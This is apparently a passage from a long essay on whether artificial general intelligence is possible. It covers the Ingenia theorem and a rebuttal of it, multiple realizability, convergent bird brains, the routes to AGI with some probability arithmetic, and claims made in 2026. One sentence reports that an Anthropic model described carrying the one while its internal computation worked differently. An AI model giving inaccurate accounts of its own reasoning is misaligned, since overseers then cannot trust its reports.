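In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its data and computing power, as properties of the universe. He says they are only empirical observations, like Moore's law about the growth of chips. The growth in training runs is also only an empirical observation.

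Even so, 10^41 is far smaller than the amount of computation AIXItl needs, a number with 300 million digits. A search that large is far beyond present computers, but no known law of physics forbids it. Nobody plans to start the search again from worms, and everything useful that researchers already know, such as how to train a network or where to find a trillion words of text, lets them skip part of it.

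### Building without explaining

Trained networks already do things that their builders can't fully explain. A small example comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 published a study of a network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They knew every number inside the network, but they had to take it apart to find its method. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and to combine the angles using the rule

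cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

Nobody had put trigonometry into the network. Training found it because it reduced the errors.

Large models are much harder to analyze. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out that the last digit is 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

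The builders know how a network's parts are arranged, how training changes them and roughly how performance improves with more data, but they cannot explain how the finished network writes a program or summarises a contract. Turing's teacher would be in much the same position. People can therefore produce complicated cognitive abilities in a machine without a theory of those abilities, so Deutsch's demand is too strong as a general rule.

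Deutsch's argument could still hold for the ability he cares about most, which is creating new explanations. Training can produce that ability only if some measure of success rewards a path of small steps toward it. Evolution shows that such a path existed at least once, but not that one starts from anything like a present language model. If Deutsch is right about partial credit, trained programs will keep improving at problems with a clear test of success but will stall on problems that require a new explanation.

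## Has it been proved that learning from human data cannot produce it?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest and four colleagues claim to have proved mathematically that no one could find a program with human abilities by learning from human behaviour in a realistic amount of time. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, in which case such a program exists. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a mind.

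### Dr Ingenia's problem

Dr Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples as she has time for. Each example consists of a situation and something a person might do in it, both written as strings of bits. She may use any method of learning, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program at most *K* bits long for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

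Pr [*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is a situation, described in at most *n* bits and drawn at random from *D*, the distribution of human situations and behaviours. Common situations therefore count for more than rare ones.
- *A*(*s*) is what the algorithm does in that situation.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The vertical bars mean "the number of", so |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the score from choosing at random.
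- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat chance.

The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable in each situation and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, a program that behaves suitably 1.1 per cent of the time passes. Dr Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, because she needs only a probability δ(*n*) of success, which can be as small as the margin.

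Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low on purpose. They argue that if this problem is intractable, building a real AGI from messy data must be even harder.

### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, n. For a 100-bit input, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

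P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a finished sudoku grid is easy to check, but finding one seems to require trying many possibilities (Quanta Magazine, 2023). If P and NP were the same, fast algorithms would exist for solving enormous sudokus and for breaking today's encryption. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

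A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, which shows how to use a solution to the new problem to solve one already known to be NP-hard.

### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string *x* of *n* bits with a one-bit label *y*, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size, however slow, is right more often than

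1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*)

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For *n* = 10,000 and *c* = ½, the advantage over guessing is less than one part in 10^30. The problem is to tell which of the two is true.

The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling them apart is NP-hard. The reduction then goes like this:

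1. Suppose that a fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as human behaviours, and set *K* = *k*. With two possible labels, chance is one half.
3. Run *M* on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

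If a perfect program exists, running *M* repeatedly will eventually produce one that does better than guessing. For example, if each run has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. Testing each program on a million new examples is enough to reliably detect an advantage over chance of one percentage point. If no program can beat chance by a detectable amount, *M* can't produce one. A fast *M* would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

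The contradiction depends on an unproved assumption. Because Hirahara's reduction uses random choices, his proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable assumes that some problem in NP has no fast algorithm, even one that uses random numbers and occasionally errs (NP ⊄ BPP). This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, but most experts accept it too. The serious objection to the Ingenia theorem is not about this assumption.

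### One distribution or every distribution

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Van Rooij and colleagues first define *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step of the reduction, *M* receives examples from an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on those examples, and then no contradiction would follow. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from *every* distribution that someone can sample efficiently and that a short program can predict.

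Learning theorists often make such broad demands deliberately. In the standard theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner must cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, describe both as worst-case requirements. An engineer building an AGI doesn't have to meet either requirement.

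If the argument were sound, it would also show that learning to label photographs even slightly better than chance is intractable. The same reduction applies when the situations are photographs and the behaviours are the labels people give them. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the computer-vision breakthrough of 2012, has 1,000 categories in its main contest. Guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time, but the best networks are right about 90 per cent of the time.

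Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intractable problem may be solvable when *n* is small. But *n* is not small for networks that label photographs, since a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, takes about 1.2 million bits. Learning to label photographs still turned out to be feasible, because photographs are a very unusual selection of all possible arrangements of pixels.

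### Hard problems with easy cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice.

A standard example is satisfiability. Suppose a manager planning a night shift has a long list of conditions, such as that Ann or Bob has to work and that Ann and Carl can't both work. The problem is to decide whether any choice of staff meets every condition. With 100 employees there are 2^100 choices, and if conditions can involve three people at a time, the problem is NP-hard. If no condition involves more than two people, a fast algorithm always solves it.

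Engineers who check computer chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. These problems come from circuits that people designed in orderly ways, and good programs exploit that order. The same programs can get stuck on much smaller problems built to be difficult. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but a chip designer can't tell from that how long a particular problem will take to solve.

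For learning from data, too, hardness in the worst case does not establish hardness in the case at hand. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes statistical problems as inherently average-case, which has long made it difficult to base claims about them on worst-case assumptions. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing already bring most of the benefits people expected if P equalled NP, without breaking encryption.

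Hirahara's own hard cases look nothing like human behaviour. In the "perfect" case, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits in *x* are 1. Hirahara notes that a standard method for solving simultaneous equations easily finds a rule of this kind that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit them. One can always write such a rule in about *n* bits, by marking which bits to count, so the size limit in the hard cases has to be smaller than the description of a single situation. AI developers can use programs far larger than that. A large language model takes up trillions of bits, while the text of a novel takes up only a few million.

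Removing the size limit would still not make every distribution learnable. Suppose the label is one bit of an encrypted version of *x*. Anyone with the key can predict it with a short, fast program, but learning to predict it from examples would mean breaking the encryption. If modern encryption is secure, no fast learner can learn every simple rule. The claim about a universal learner is therefore almost certainly true, but it is not a claim about people.

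### Inductive bias

The examples a learner has seen never determine what it should do in a new case. After 2, 4, 6, most people expect 8. But the formula

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

also gives 2, 4 and 6 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and then gives 14. To prefer 8, a learner needs an inductive bias, in this case one towards simpler formulas. A neural network's bias comes from how its parts connect, how training adjusts them and where they start.

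The "No Free Lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996, show precisely why a learner needs bias. Suppose there are eight possible cases, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of them. The other two can be labelled 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all four are equally likely, any prediction method gets one of the two right on average. More generally, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible labelling.

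The no-free-lunch theorems average a learner's performance over every possible labelling, giving each equal weight, and in almost all labellings the seen cases have nothing to do with the unseen ones. The theorems imply that a learner has to make assumptions and will do badly where these are false. They don't imply that general-purpose learning is impossible, as people sometimes conclude. One set of assumptions could still work across all the subjects people deal with, because those subjects come from one world and share many regularities.

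In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training standard networks on photographs with random labels. The networks memorised nearly all the labels, but this couldn't help them label new photographs. The same kind of network generalises well when trained on the true labels. Its success depends on its bias matching the regularities in photographs.

The Ingenia theorem goes beyond No Free Lunch in one respect, because its hard cases contain a regularity. A short program predicts them perfectly, but finding that program in time is difficult. Assuming that *some* short program fits the data is therefore not enough to make learning fast. The learner also needs a bias towards the right kind of program.

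Children seem to have a starting point that helps them learn, since they learn to talk from a tiny share of all possible conversations. If brains are computers, as van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument, then a child's brain is a computer that learns human behaviour within a few years. They could reply that evolution has prepared the child's brain for this. That is surely true, but it means the right starting point makes the problem tractable, and their theorem doesn't show that a machine couldn't have one too.

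### The case that today's systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues expect people to point to the success of current AI systems. They answer that impressive results come from undemanding tests, and that the systems' likeness to people disappears under more rigorous testing. They write that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations".

Rigorous tests find strange failures, and these are good evidence about the systems tested. But the theorem's standard is much lower than human likeness. It weights situations by how often they occur, so a program can be wrong in exponentially many rare ones and still pass. If the behaviours are typed replies, the chance score is practically zero, because almost every random string of characters is nonsense. A chatbot that answers even one ordinary question in ten sensibly scores far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues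 hold that today's systems fail even this standard, which is hard to believe for ordinary conversation.

They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building language, perception and reasoning separately. If building the parts and combining them were both tractable, building the whole would be too, which would contradict the theorem. This argument is valid, but it uses the theorem as a premise and so has the same gap.

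The claim has appeared in weaker and stronger forms. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek, an online journal of Dutch studies, describes a talk in which van Rooij presented the weaker form, that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That proviso makes the claim easier to defend, because a suitable inductive bias is such an assumption. In a 2026 article on psychology and AI, van Rooij and Guest dropped the proviso and wrote that the Sun would die before machine learning produced an AGI. They cited the 2024 theorem and offered no new proof.

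Their article also distinguishes tasks from capacities. Labelling photographs is a task, while vision is a capacity that people use in an unlimited range of situations, so success on ImageNet does not amount to human vision. This is a fair point about how much ImageNet shows, but it doesn't fix the proof, because the reduction never mentions capacities and would work for either tasks or capacities.

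### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy identifies two main barriers to repairing the proof. First, it would need a precise definition of "human-like". At present *D* can be any distribution, and replacing it with the distribution of human behaviour would require a mathematical statement of what sets that behaviour apart, which nobody can yet give. Second, the proof would have to address inductive bias by showing that every learning system people could build either has the wrong bias for this distribution or takes too long even with the right one.

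Another possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that contains hard problems, and encryption is again an example. Someone who has memorised a secret key can encode messages with pen and paper, and no machine could learn to imitate her from the coded messages alone. But no other person could either, and an AGI that had the key could encode messages as well as she does. A successful repair would have to define a set of situations that people learn to handle, that any AGI must handle too, and that no machine could learn to handle from the evidence available to it. Guerzhoy regards defining such a set as a further barrier.

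His rebuttal removes an argument that learning must fail, but doesn't show that it will succeed. Networks might have the wrong bias for some part of human thinking, or need more data than people can ever produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also use their theorem against the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI. They say that anyone who claims this needs a method and a proof that it will find a suitable program in a realistic time. Nobody has published such a proof.

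## How many routes are there, and could they all fail together?

If learning from human data can't produce AGI, another method still might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that would greatly exceed human abilities. According to *SRG 4*, a summary for an online reading group, he listed several paths to such machines and held that their number should make us more confident of getting there eventually. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation that year, he wrote of "several paths of development that should get there eventually", though he didn't know which would get there first.

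Some of the book's paths, such as genetic selection for intelligence, links between brains and computers, and better organisations, would not themselves produce an AGI. Bostrom thought that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so these paths might still help indirectly. His article divides the work on machines more finely, into borrowing principles from the brain, starting from pure mathematics, searching by brute force, and copying a brain.

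A review on the website Fourmilab calls the book's routes "largely independent of one another". A commenter in the reading group disagreed: "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." There are several routes only if quite different mechanisms can do the same cognitive work. Even then, having more routes helps little if one obstacle blocks them all.

### Can different mechanisms have the same abilities?

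The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to attack the view that every type of mental state is identical to some type of brain state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, he pointed out that if pain were one particular physical state, every creature in pain would have to be in that state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ greatly, and a robot or a Martian might feel it too. Putnam thought they almost certainly would not all share one physical state, and a single mental state with two different mechanisms was enough to refute the view.

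Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Economics has laws about money, but coins, banknotes and cheques have nothing interesting in common physically. Physics can describe each payment without having any law about payments. Fodor thought the same was true of psychology, so its laws might hold for any system with the right organisation, whatever it is made of.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* treats multiple realizability as an empirical claim. Scientists could have found that memory depends on the same neural processes in all creatures, just as all water is H₂O. They did not, so memory, unlike water, is probably multiply realizable.

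In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that defenders of multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical mechanisms can produce the same mental state, describe minds in less detail than brains. These defenders count an octopus's hunger and a person's as the same state because both lead to eating, but count small differences between neurons as different mechanisms. Bechtel and Mundale argued that minds and brains match much better when described at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision from monkeys, which would be surprising if every species had its own mechanism.

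Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma in 2000. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so they count as one mechanism. A lever and a pump might remove a cork in different ways, but then the only laws that hold for both may be dull ones, such as that both remove corks. Mark Couch made a related point about eyes. Octopuses and primates can both see, but their eyes respond to different light and at different speeds, so the two abilities are similar but not identical.

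These are good objections to the conclusion that psychology can't be reduced to brain science, but they do little to weaken the case for AGI. AGI requires a machine to do the same work as people, but not to have exactly the same mental states. Shapiro's dilemma still matters in practice, because if two designs for intelligence have little in common, engineers who have mastered one may learn almost nothing from it about the other.

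John Bickle offered evidence that some mechanisms are less varied than they look. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. Researchers have altered a single protein in the chain and produced animals that learn normally but soon forget. However, these animals share a distant ancestor, and evolution may have kept a mechanism that worked. Computers also store lasting records without any of those molecules.

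### Separately evolved intelligence

Abilities that evolved separately are a better test, because common ancestry can't explain why they are alike. Mammals think largely with the neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds have no neocortex, and for much of the twentieth century anatomists thought they acted on reflex. But some birds make tools, handle abstract numbers, reason about causes and anticipate the future about as well as some mammals, according to *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (2017). In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün said that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

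Biologists had long disagreed about where birds got these abilities. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the dorsal ventricular ridge, a lump of tissue in the bird brain, contains circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different regions, so he concluded that they had evolved separately.

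Three studies in the journal *Science* in February 2025 brought the two kinds of evidence together. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals process sensory signals in a circuit where one group of neurons receives the signals, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. To find out when each group forms, the team injected chick embryos at three stages of development with a chemical that labels newly formed cells. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse's neocortex other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryo, and their excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, develop into different types.

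Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the brain circuits of birds and mammals evolved separately but came to work alike. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compared them with the wings of birds and bats. A Heidelberg group reported in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but that many of their excitatory neurons have diverged.

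So evolution started with some of the same parts both times. The third study found stretches of DNA that influence the development of these regions in mice, chickens and humans. Specialists still disagree about how to sum this up. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, thinks Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's view.

The studies show that planning and tool use don't require a layered cortex. They are weaker evidence about machines, because both kinds of brain are made of neurons and no bird does everything that people do. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for making an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. Octopuses solve puzzles with brains organised very differently from ours, so the limits may be looser for other animals. But if few designs work, routes that look different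 may have to lead to the same one.

### Aeroplanes and birds

People who think an AGI need not resemble a brain often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The lift on a wing is

*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the wing's speed through it, *S* the wing's area and *C* a number that depends on its shape and angle. The formula applies to a gliding gull and to an airliner. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift, so a rigid wing will do if something else supplies the speed. The English engineer George Cayley separated lift from propulsion in this way in 1799. A bird's wing does both jobs at once, but a flying machine doesn't have to copy it.

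The comparison with flight shows that the mechanism found in nature need not be the only one. It is weaker evidence about whether engineers will find another one for intelligence. The Wright brothers could measure lift on its own, and in 1901 they tested about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel. Nobody has a formula that breaks general intelligence into quantities that engineers can improve separately.

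Aeroplanes also can't do everything birds do. No airliner can land on a twig, find its fuel in a field or heal a damaged wing. Under the strict definition, an AGI has to do all the cognitive work people do, so building one is more like matching a bird at everything than like carrying passengers. The aeroplane's counterpart would be a machine that did some of this work superbly and couldn't do the rest.

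### The routes people are trying

In 2026, the best-funded route, and the one with the most capable general systems, is to train very large neural networks. A network first learns to predict text, pictures or other data. It then attempts problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good answers. In a 2025 paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek described using this method on a language model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent, and it began to check its own work without being given worked solutions at that stage. Builders can use this method on problems they don't know how to solve, as long as they have a way to recognise a solution.

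Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" he proposed that machines should learn a world model, a means of predicting what their actions will lead to, and plan with it. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves. In LeCun's design, an encoder *E* therefore reduces each scene to a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor *P* uses the current scene *x* and an action *a* to predict the list for the next scene *y*. Training reduces the error

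| *P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*) |

If the encoder turned every scene into the same numbers, the error could fall to zero but the predictions would be useless, so the builders have to add something that prevents this. They also have to specify which outcomes the machine should prefer. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) followed this approach. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot. Robot arms that used it to plan could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data, and succeeded in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. LeCun left Meta at about the end of 2025 to start a company devoted to world models.

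Symbolic systems work with explicit statements and rules, and Cyc showed how hard it is to write enough of these by hand. Program synthesis avoids some of that labour by searching for a program that fits a set of examples. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 20 possible instructions, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, programs of ten instructions. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, reduces the search by saving useful pieces of the programs it finds and reusing them as new instructions. If one saved piece replaces five of the ten instructions, the program shrinks to six instructions chosen from 21, which leaves about 86 million candidates. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which pieces a new problem will need.

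Other hybrids combine a neural network's guesses with exact rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model suggests adding a point or a line to a diagram, and a symbolic program deduces everything that follows. The pair solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The approach works best when the builders can supply a precise language and a reliable way of checking answers, as in mathematics, but nobody has a comparable language for tasks such as handling an angry customer.

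People who use artificial evolution, the method behind the Sussex oscillator, need to know very little about the solution but must devise the test that decides which designs survive. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google started with empty programs and let evolution add basic mathematical operations. The process rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. That is impressive, but the problems were small image-recognition tasks. By the mid-2020s researchers mostly used evolution as one part of a larger system.

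Another group of projects imitates the brain's hardware. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, simulates up to 1.15 billion simple spiking neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. Its builders have to know which features of the brain are worth copying. An Australian company, Cortical Labs, uses living neurons instead. In 2022 its researchers grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to the video game Pong. The neurons received a predictable electrical signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Within five minutes, the cultures were keeping the ball in play slightly longer, which is still very far from general intelligence. The company began selling a device based on this work in 2025.

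Brain emulation has so far produced partial models of worms and flies. AI researchers have disagreed strongly about whether it is a serious route. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46 per cent of those at AGI conferences did.

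| Route | What its builders must know | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large trained networks | How to train them, where to get data, how to score success | In wide use, with the broadest abilities |
| Learned world models | Which details to predict, which outcomes to prefer | Simple robot tasks and video games |
| Symbolic and hybrid systems | A precise language and a way to check answers | Strong in mathematics and puzzles |
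| Artificial evolution | A test that rewards useful intermediate steps | Mostly part of larger systems |
| Brain-inspired chips and living tissue | Which features of the brain matter, how to teach the tissue | Specialised chips, simple games |
| Brain emulation | How neurons connect, respond and change | Partial models of small animals |

The number of routes depends on how finely one divides them, much as Bechtel and Mundale said of mental states. World models are also neural networks, so a stricter count would group them with the large trained networks and leave five routes.

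### The arithmetic of several chances

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each of five routes has a 30 per cent chance of ever leading to AGI. The percentage expresses how unsure we are that the route can work at all, however long people pursue it. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

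1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Now suppose that there is a one-in-two chance that some shared obstacle blocks all five. If there is no such obstacle, each route has a 60 per cent chance, independently of the others. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, because half of 60 is 30. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

½ × (1 − 0.4^5) ≈ 49%

Each route, taken alone, has the same chance of success in both cases. More routes would help a great deal in the first case, where they are independent, but hardly at all in the second, where they share an obstacle. With ten independent routes, the chance of at least one success rises to 97 per cent, whereas with the shared obstacle it can never exceed 50 per cent, however many routes there are.

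The two cases also differ in what a failure implies. Suppose that one route turns out to be a dead end. If the routes are independent, each of the others still has a 30 per cent chance. If they may share an obstacle, the failure is evidence that the obstacle exists. Its probability rises from 50 per cent to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%

and the chance for each remaining route falls to about 17 per cent. A success would be equally informative. It would prove that nothing blocks all the routes, and the chance for each of the others would rise to 60 per cent.

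A single route that avoids the obstacle raises the chance of success considerably. If the obstacle can block only four of the routes, and the fifth has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. Bostrom's argument therefore depends more on how different the routes' weaknesses are than on how many routes there are.

Many routes to a goal can all fail for the same reason, and perpetual-motion machines are an extreme case. Inventors have designed them with weights, magnets, floats and sponges, but this variety is no evidence that one will work, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. No known law rules out general intelligence, since brains have it. Any obstacle that blocked every route to artificial general intelligence would therefore have to be a limit on what people can find out or build.

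### What could block several routes at once?

The impossibility arguments would rule out different routes. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that nobody can ever model a system like the brain or the world it deals with, every route that relies on algorithms would fail. Penrose's argument would also rule out all digital computers, but perhaps not living neurons on a chip, which might use whatever physics the brain uses. The Ingenia theorem, even with a repaired proof, would concern learning from human behaviour, so it wouldn't directly apply to artificial evolution in a simulated world or to a model built from the structure of a brain.

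Practical obstacles, such as a shortage of data, are harder to sort. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text written by people. They expected developers to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. That is a problem for networks that learn from text, but AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million computer-generated examples. Evolution can produce its own experience in a simulation, and emulation needs brain scans. Because the routes need different kinds of information, running out of one kind would not stop them all.

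Energy is an obstacle mainly for routes that need enormous amounts of computation, such as rerunning evolution. It can't make artificial general intelligence impossible in principle, because the brain runs on so little energy.

Learning continually is a more serious candidate. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, so adjusting them for a new task can make it worse at an old one. A network trained to read French invoices may get worse at French if it is then trained only on German ones. Networks can also become less able to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on a series of 2,000 tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early in the series to 77 per cent at the end, about the level of a much simpler method. The team largely prevented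 the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units.

This problem affects language models, world models and any hybrid that contains a neural network. A purely symbolic system can add a fact without disturbing the others. A brain emulation would have the brain's own solution if its builders had discovered how connections change with experience. Failure to solve the problem in trained networks would therefore set back most current work but leave some routes open.

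The most widely shared obstacle is knowing what to aim for. Reinforcement learning needs a score, evolution needs a test of fitness, program synthesis needs examples or a specification, and a planner with a world model needs preferences. Even the neurons that played Pong needed a signal that distinguished a hit from a miss. One commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thought estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution leave out this harder part of the problem. Someone would have to design a series of tests that general intelligence passes and specialised tricks do not, and nobody knows exactly which pressures produced human intelligence. If Deutsch is right that partial successes don't add up to creativity, all these methods could stall at the same point.

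Emulation mostly avoids this difficulty, because its builders try to match a brain and can measure the match without defining intelligence. Emulation is therefore more valuable to the case for AGI than its slow progress suggests. It has severe difficulties of its own, but most of them differ from those of the other routes, as with the separate fifth route in the arithmetic.

Tosches's suggestion that few designs work could count for or against the many-paths argument. If so, most projects that start from a poor design will fail. But evolution arrived at similar circuits in birds and mammals through different paths of development, which suggests that a search can find a rare design from more than one starting point. However, vertebrates all started with much the same neurons and kind of body, and a trained network or a symbolic program starts with neither.

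### Are the routes merging?

Progress on one route can also help another. Bostrom expected work on emulation to yield ideas for brain-inspired AI before anyone had a complete emulation. By 2025 the most obvious example was researchers' use of language models to improve older kinds of search.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines three of the routes. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. A language model suggests changes to the program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and an evolutionary procedure selects which versions the model works on next. The language model replaces random mutations with changes a programmer might make, and the scoring filters out its mistakes.

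AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The usual method for 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 7, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind described AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement in this setting for 56 years.

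A similar project, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), applied the idea to a programming assistant. Jenny Zhang and colleagues let the assistant rewrite its own code, tested each version and kept a varied collection of them. The assistant's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. These rewrites changed only the code around the assistant's language model, not the model itself.

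Merging routes can make success more likely, because one part can make up for another's weakness. For example, a symbolic checker can't generate ideas, but it can catch errors in the plausible ones a language model produces. Each of these combined systems still needs an automatic test of success, so merging doesn't solve the problem of knowing what to aim for. It also leaves fewer independent attempts. If the projects in program synthesis, evolution and robotics all rely on the same kind of language model, a basic limit in those models could hold all of them back, and counting them as three routes would exaggerate the chance that one succeeds.

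Emulation has stayed more separate, although its researchers use trained networks to trace neurons through images of brain tissue. Those networks only have to recognise the edges of cells, which they already do and would still do even if no trained network ever became generally intelligent.

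## Do the AI systems of 2026 settle the question?

A single working AGI would settle the question, because anything that exists is possible. It would show that a suitable program exists, that people can obtain it and that at least one method of obtaining it works. No number of failures would show that AGI is impossible, because the next system might succeed. A long run of failures is only evidence that the methods behind them share a weakness.

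A system that isn't an AGI can still matter, if it does something that an argument for impossibility said no machine could do.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out.

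Both had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World, Brockman had put himself "70 to 80%" of the way there and expected an uneven system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Huang had already said that AGI existed, but he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that soon fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. People built Nvidia, so on the strict definition his estimate counts against his claim that AGI exists.

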